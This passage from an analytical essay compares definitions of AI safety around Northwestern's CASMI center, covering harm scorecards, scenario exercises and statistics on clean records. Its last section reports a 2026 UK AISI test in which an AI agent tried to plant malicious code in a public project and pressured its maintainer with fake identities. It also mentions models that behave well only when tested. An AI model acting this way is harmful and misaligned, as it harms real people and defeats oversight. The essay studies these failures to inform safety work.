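- Program B: 10 × 2 = 20 QALYs lost, and 10 × 6 + 20 × 3 = 120 staff hours

Program A would save 10 years of healthy life for 30 extra hours of work, and most hospitals would find that an easy choice.

The facial-recognition case is harder. Product A saves 2.1 QALYs and Product B saves 1.7, but people rate their privacy discomfort at 7 out of 10 for Product A and 3 out of 10 for Product B. The buyer has to decide how much privacy 0.4 QALYs is worth. Jenkins and Nericcio did not cover how to combine such scores in their project, and they say that judgment is unavoidable. This seems right, although it makes the scorecard more modest than the "holy grail" of quantified ethics they hoped to approach.

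They did not test the scorecard on a real decision. Their three cases are "lightly fictionalized", and they leave pilot projects to future work. They want a non-expert to be able to complete an assessment within a few hours, but the hard part would be finding trustworthy figures. They acknowledge that a model's effects also depend on its users, and give a case from Kentucky, where judges could override an algorithm that advised on bail. The judges did so disproportionately for Black defendants, who ended up with higher bail, and an assessment of the algorithm alone would have missed this.

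### Asking doctors, lawyers and journalists

When no data exist yet, an evaluator can ask the people who know the work. On June 24 and 25, 2024, CASMI and the Rockefeller Foundation brought together practitioners from medicine, law and journalism. CASMI published the resulting report, *AI Safety*, that September. It criticizes debates about AI for dwelling on abstractions such as fairness, transparency and bias, which "sound good but often lack true meaning." It also objects to testing that ignores human habits, noting that cars remind drivers to fasten their seatbelts because people predictably fail to do so.

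Participants first wrote down as many benefits and harms as they could, grouped similar ones and ranked them by impact. They then turned the most important into questions beginning "How might we?" The lists are disappointing: the one for law includes "Lack of transparency" and "Ethical concerns," abstractions that the introduction rejects, and lists privacy, leaks of private information and breaches of confidentiality separately. Most entries would fit any profession. A few could only have come from people who know legal work, such as the worry that software might reward lawyers for closing many cases instead of handling them well.

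The second exercise worked better. Mixed groups of practitioners and technologists wrote short stories set a few years ahead, each about generative AI, predictive analytics or recommendation systems. In one, Bill Howard notices a dark spot on his skin, and his wife eventually persuades him to visit a crowded local clinic. A machine-learning model classifies the spot as a benign mole, and the exhausted doctor immediately agrees and sends him home. The spot keeps growing, and months later a dermatologist recognizes it as skin cancer. The model had learned from images taken by a different kind of machine, and small differences between the sensors made it classify every spot at this clinic as benign.

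This story is more useful than an entry reading "bias" or "inaccuracy" because it shows where someone could have stepped in. The developer could have tested the model on the clinic's machine, and the clinic could have noticed that the model never reported cancer. A doctor with more time might have looked again. Other groups imagined a judge who accepts one suggested phrase after another from software trained on his past rulings, and a mock trial in which the young lawyers all give nearly the same answer because they prepared with the same tools.

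A third exercise dealt with how each profession learns about harm. Hospitals have incident reports, lawyers have ethics complaints, and journalists have fact-checking. The lawyers suggested that the American Bar Association keep a register of AI incidents and that their profession adopt the hospital practice of meeting to review cases that went wrong.

CASMI planned to build on these channels by having professional organizations collect cases from their members and send members a tool for writing scenarios. Law, medical and journalism schools, beginning with Northwestern's, would check the material. Editors would then write it up in forms including case studies for executives, design documents for developers and briefs for regulators. The center also proposed using the scenarios as part of the AI Incident Database, which would need care because invented stories could easily distort counts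 of real incidents.

### Do the scenarios predict real harm?

The 2024 meeting showed that practitioners can write specific and plausible stories in a group session. Its report overstates this result when it says the meeting "demonstrated the effectiveness of scenario-writing" as a way of anticipating problems. Elsewhere, the report more accurately calls the exercise a proof of concept.

Larger studies have the same limitation. In one listed on CASMI's *Outcomes* page, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos asked 106 Americans to write stories about the future effects of personal chatbots. In another, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos had GPT-4 write pairs of scenarios about AI in the media, with and without the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. They then asked 234 people to judge the scenarios' severity, plausibility, magnitude and effect on vulnerable groups. These studies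 show what people fear and whether they expect a law to help, but they cannot establish whether the harms will happen. Nothing listed on the page compares scenarios with later events.

Researchers could make such a comparison by sealing a set of scenarios, waiting three years, and having people who had not seen them collect the harms that occurred in the same profession. They could then calculate how many of the scenarios came true and, more importantly for prevention, how many of the actual harms the scenarios had described. A control group that only read old incident reports would help separate foresight from general knowledge. The mole story, for example, relies on spurious correlations, a weakness of image models that researchers, including some on CASMI's own list, were already studying.

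A low score would not necessarily make scenarios worthless. If a clinic reads the story about Bill Howard and tests its model on its own machine, the harm never occurs and the prediction fails. A fairer test would be whether teams that write scenarios find more faults before release than teams that spend the same time on a checklist. Until someone makes that comparison, scenarios are best used to decide what to check, not to judge how likely or serious a harm is.

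### CASMI's activity in 2025 and 2026

There is little sign that the center carried out its plans for collecting cases. As of July 2026, the newest dated item on CASMI's list of outputs was the Rockefeller report of September 2024. Northwestern Engineering's *AI Is Fast. AI Is Smart. But Is It Safe?* reports that the center won a Chicago Innovation Award that November. No projects newly funded in 2025 or 2026 have come to light. The list may be out of date, and researchers the center once supported may have published under other affiliations.

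CASMI's funding is also unclear. The original $7 million commitment was for three years from early 2022, so it would have ended around the start of 2025. No public announcement of a renewal or closure has turned up. In June 2026 its home page still described it as "sponsored by UL Research Institutes," and in July Northwestern Engineering's *Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence* page still listed the partnership.

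## Other definitions of AI safety and where they disagree, 2021–2026

Between 2021 and 2025, machine-learning researchers, safety engineers and philosophers each defined AI safety differently. None of the proposals below assesses CASMI, so how it fits each definition is inferred from its own documents. Those documents contain little about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend.

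### Four other definitions

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, defined the field as machine-learning research that makes adopting the technology more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks." Long-tail risks are rare events that can do great damage. The agenda has four parts:

- Robustness is the ability to withstand attacks and unusual events, such as a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down.
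- Monitoring means detecting hazards, including abilities that a model's developers did not know it had.
- Alignment means giving a system good objectives and making sure it pursues them.
- Systemic safety means strengthening a system's surroundings, for example by using machine learning to defend computer networks.

Much of CASMI's roadmap fits this agenda. Its questions about people who trust machines too much belong under monitoring, and its theme on proxies belongs under alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a program that scored highly in a boat-racing game by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. The health-cost program likewise did well on a measure that was a poor guide to the real goal. However, Hendrycks and colleagues support work on fairness but treat it as a related field outside their agenda, which excludes discrimination, one of CASMI's main concerns.

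The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, lists the 2021 paper among its research. In *CAIS AI Safety Research*, the nonprofit says it now focuses on "high-consequence, societal-scale risks." In 2026 it published a test of how often AI agents cheat on difficult assignments and a method for reducing hidden political bias in language models. The second project overlaps with CASMI's interest in harm to society. Unlike CASMI, the Center for AI Safety rules out research that makes AI safer only by making it more capable in general. If a generally more capable model missed fewer skin cancers, CASMI could count that as preventing harm.

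In *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024), Ibrahim Habli, a safety engineer at the University of York, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI." Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Habli considers acceptability a social question that the people a system affects, or representatives they trust, should help answer.

This definition is the closest of the four to CASMI's view. Unlike the white paper's four meanings of "safe", however, it covers risks that have not yet caused harm, such as those from Waymo's cars in freeway construction zones. It also counts a system that occasionally hurts people as safe if the risk is acceptable, whereas the white paper's ultimate goal is no harm at all.

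The broadest definition comes from the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), who argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project belongs to the field if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. They reject narrower views that limit the field to catastrophes or to the methods of safety engineering. Nearly all of CASMI's work fits this definition. A possible exception is its objection to using perfect crime predictions in parole hearings, which depends on what parole is for. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place many questions about power and legitimacy outside safety, because people can object to an arrangement for reasons other than harm.

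Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, trace how the meaning of "safety" has changed. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to widen in meaning. "Bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression among children. It spread outward to adults at work and people online, and downward to milder acts, including unintentional ones. Fearnley and Habli start from a common definition in safety science, freedom from unacceptable risk to human health, property and the environment. They describe AI safety as having spread outward from there to systemic injustice and human extinction, and downward to everyday mental wellbeing, but do not say whether this is progress.

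By this measure, CASMI has broadened the meaning of "safety" in both directions. Its sponsor began by working to prevent electrical fires, which fit the baseline. The white paper adds discriminatory hiring and social media feeds that make people feel worse about their bodies.

The table applies the definitions to four examples. The verdicts are inferences, since none of these works makes the comparison.

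| Harm | CASMI | Hendrycks and colleagues | Habli | Harding and Kirk-Giannini | Safety-science baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless car injures a pedestrian | Yes | Yes | If the risk is unacceptable | Yes | If the risk is unacceptable |
| A hiring program discriminates against women | Yes | Related field | If the risk is unacceptable | Yes | At most a secondary concern |
| A feed slightly lowers millions of users' mood | Yes | Yes, as a badly chosen objective | If the risk is unacceptable | Yes | No |
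| A future AI escapes human control | In principle, but little studied | Yes, a priority | If the risk is unacceptable | Yes | No, according to Fearnley and Habli |

The last verdict is debatable, because an AI that killed people would damage human health. Fearnley and Habli count extinction risk as a new kind of concern partly because it is speculative and partly because it includes the loss of human agency.

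### All harm or only grave harm

Reed Albergotti, a technology journalist whom Fearnley and Habli quote, compares broad definitions of AI safety to making the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration responsible for workplace discrimination as well as workers' physical safety. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun." Both fear that AI safety will take on more than it can handle and lose any clear meaning.

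If a safety benchmark mixes safety with other good qualities, a developer can present an ordinary gain in ability as a gain in safety, a practice researchers call "safetywashing."

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that a line between grave and lesser harm would separate problems with the same cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material. Some catastrophes are also larger versions of familiar harms. Researchers who study misinformation, for instance, already know something about how AI could undermine a democracy.

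Harding and Kirk-Giannini also object that, under a narrow definition, two teams could run nearly identical experiments on a current model and only the team that mentioned future catastrophes would get credit for safety research. They add that a narrow definition might help companies, which could talk about distant disasters while resisting regulation of present harm. They call this "safety-washing," the same abuse that supporters of the narrow definition say a broad one encourages.

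Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, which draws on a review of 383 papers, adds that a narrow focus sidelines engineers who are already fixing unreliable systems. It recommends emphasizing risks that people can already measure without ignoring unlikely catastrophes.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case against an arbitrary line is convincing, but their argument that a broad field would prevent more harm is weaker. They imagine a research community that ranks every project by how much harm it is expected to prevent, and conclude that any restriction would make the community less effective, which is almost true by definition. Actual funders would have to compare a small chance of disaster with a common but minor injury, and the white paper's diagram of severity and scale doesn't show how to do this. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophes would not rank higher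 than other work, but they offer no estimate.

It is more reasonable to demand precision of a particular claim about a system than of a whole field. Safety engineers already have a suitable tool, the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The practice began in Britain's nuclear industry more than six decades ago. A hospital could write one safety case about missed cancers and another about unequal treatment without first deciding what AI safety means.

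CASMI's white paper already meets part of what a safety case requires, because it calls for identifying the specific harms a system causes. A safety case must also define how much of each harm would be acceptable, which the white paper doesn't do.

### Past harm and unprecedented harm

CASMI wants developers to learn from records of past incidents, but a clean record proves less than it seems to. Suppose people have used a system *n* times without an incident. Suppose also that the uses are independent and that each has the same probability *p* of causing an incident. The chance of a clean record is then:

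(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest incident rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a record, set this chance to 5 percent. When *p* is small, the answer is close to:

*p* = 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

After 1,000 uses without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, ten million uses would produce about 30,000 incidents. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million uses without an incident.

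This weak assurance becomes even weaker when the system changes. Suppose the developer updated the model after the first 900 of those 1,000 uses. Only the last 100 involve the current version, so the possible rate rises to about 3 in 100, ten times as high. The first 900 still count if the developer has good reason to think that the update did not affect the risk, but that reason has to come from outside the record.

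A change of surroundings has the same effect. Bill Howard's clinic would have learned almost nothing from a thousand correct diagnoses on the kind of machine that produced the training images.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect such surprises to become more common. Larger versions of the language model GPT-3 learned to do arithmetic without being explicitly trained to. A future system might also behave well only when it recognizes that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did when regulators measured their emissions. In that case, more tests of the same kind would add false confidence.

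They also point out that strong regulation usually follows a disaster. People in aviation say their regulations are "written in blood." Investigating a crash makes another one less likely, but it can't undo the harm to the passengers on the first plane.

Engineers in older safety fields have a good reply, because they also look for hazards before accidents happen. They list the hazards of a new design, then estimate how likely each is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. One of Habli's examples is a vision system that misreads a "slow down" sign in fog. Engineers can identify this hazard and test for it before anyone crashes.

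CASMI takes the same view when it looks ahead. The scenarios that doctors, lawyers and journalists wrote in 2024 are a rough form of hazard analysis. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that a framework built from past incidents would mainly stop developers from repeating mistakes.

The reply is less reassuring for general-purpose AI, because hazard analysis depends on knowing what a system is for and where people will use it. Habli says that developers of general-purpose models often deliberately avoid specifying this, while the companies that deploy the models often cannot inspect them or their training data. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), which he co-wrote, applies established safety principles to both narrow and general-purpose systems, with particular attention to new hazardous behavior in the most advanced models. But someone has to think of that behavior before a safety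 case can address it, and theories about how capable agents might act are likely to be more useful for this than records of past accidents.

### Whether prevention has to wait

Einarsson and colleagues thought that prevention had to wait until existing harm was remedied. Researchers at CoRe Safe AI, a Carnegie Mellon University center that tries to identify problems that are not yet visible, have nearly the opposite worry. *Conceptual Research on Safe AI* calls experiments on current models "an important advance," but warns that focusing entirely on today's systems could draw attention away from future problems. The center is not responding to CASMI, and the contrast between them is an inference.

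The white paper's claim is hard to defend if it is about timing. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report for the US Department of Defense that found that about 75 percent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in development. A team that waited for others to repair older products would miss that period. Some existing harms, such as radicalization through recommendation systems, may never be completely fixed.

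The claim is more plausible if it means that, by correcting harm, developers learn how to prevent it. CoRe Safe AI similarly accepts that experiments on current systems should inform theory.

An incident in July 2026 tests both readings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated network 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet. Nine of the 10 involved Claude Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

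In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible to solve as intended, but the model sometimes acted the same way when it had the instructions it needed.

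In October, AISI (2026) examined the incident as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended or respect its limits. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation, studied the model's reasoning and asked it about the limits of its task. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

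Someone who assessed the model only by asking such questions would have received reassuring answers and missed the behavior. CASMI's work on measurement deals with this problem of validity, although AISI does not make the connection.

The white paper's account of causes only partly explains the incident. Oversights in the test's design contributed to it, as they do to many harms to individuals. An investigator studying the people and institutions around the model would notice the open internet connection, the lack of live monitoring and the maintainer's alertness. Those facts explain how the model got as far as it did and why it failed, but not why it attacked people it could identify as real. Alignment research addresses that question, which in this case is about how an existing model behaved.

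A short clean record is also weak evidence. The five models with no recorded violations had only 44 runs between them. Even if these had been independent runs of a single model, the rule of three would allow a violation rate as high as about 7 percent. Their independence was doubtful because one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used.

The history of the problem supports CoRe Safe AI's case for thinking ahead. In 2021, without an incident like this one to learn from, Hendrycks and colleagues warned that advanced agents might deceive people because deception helped them reach an objective. But the warning did not prevent the incident. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

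AISI's response is evidence against the strict version of the white paper's claim. By August, AISI was building tighter internet controls and live monitoring while still investigating why the model had acted as it did. These measures can limit harm from future models whether or not anyone corrects Mythos 5, although AISI learned how badly it needed them from an incident with an existing model.
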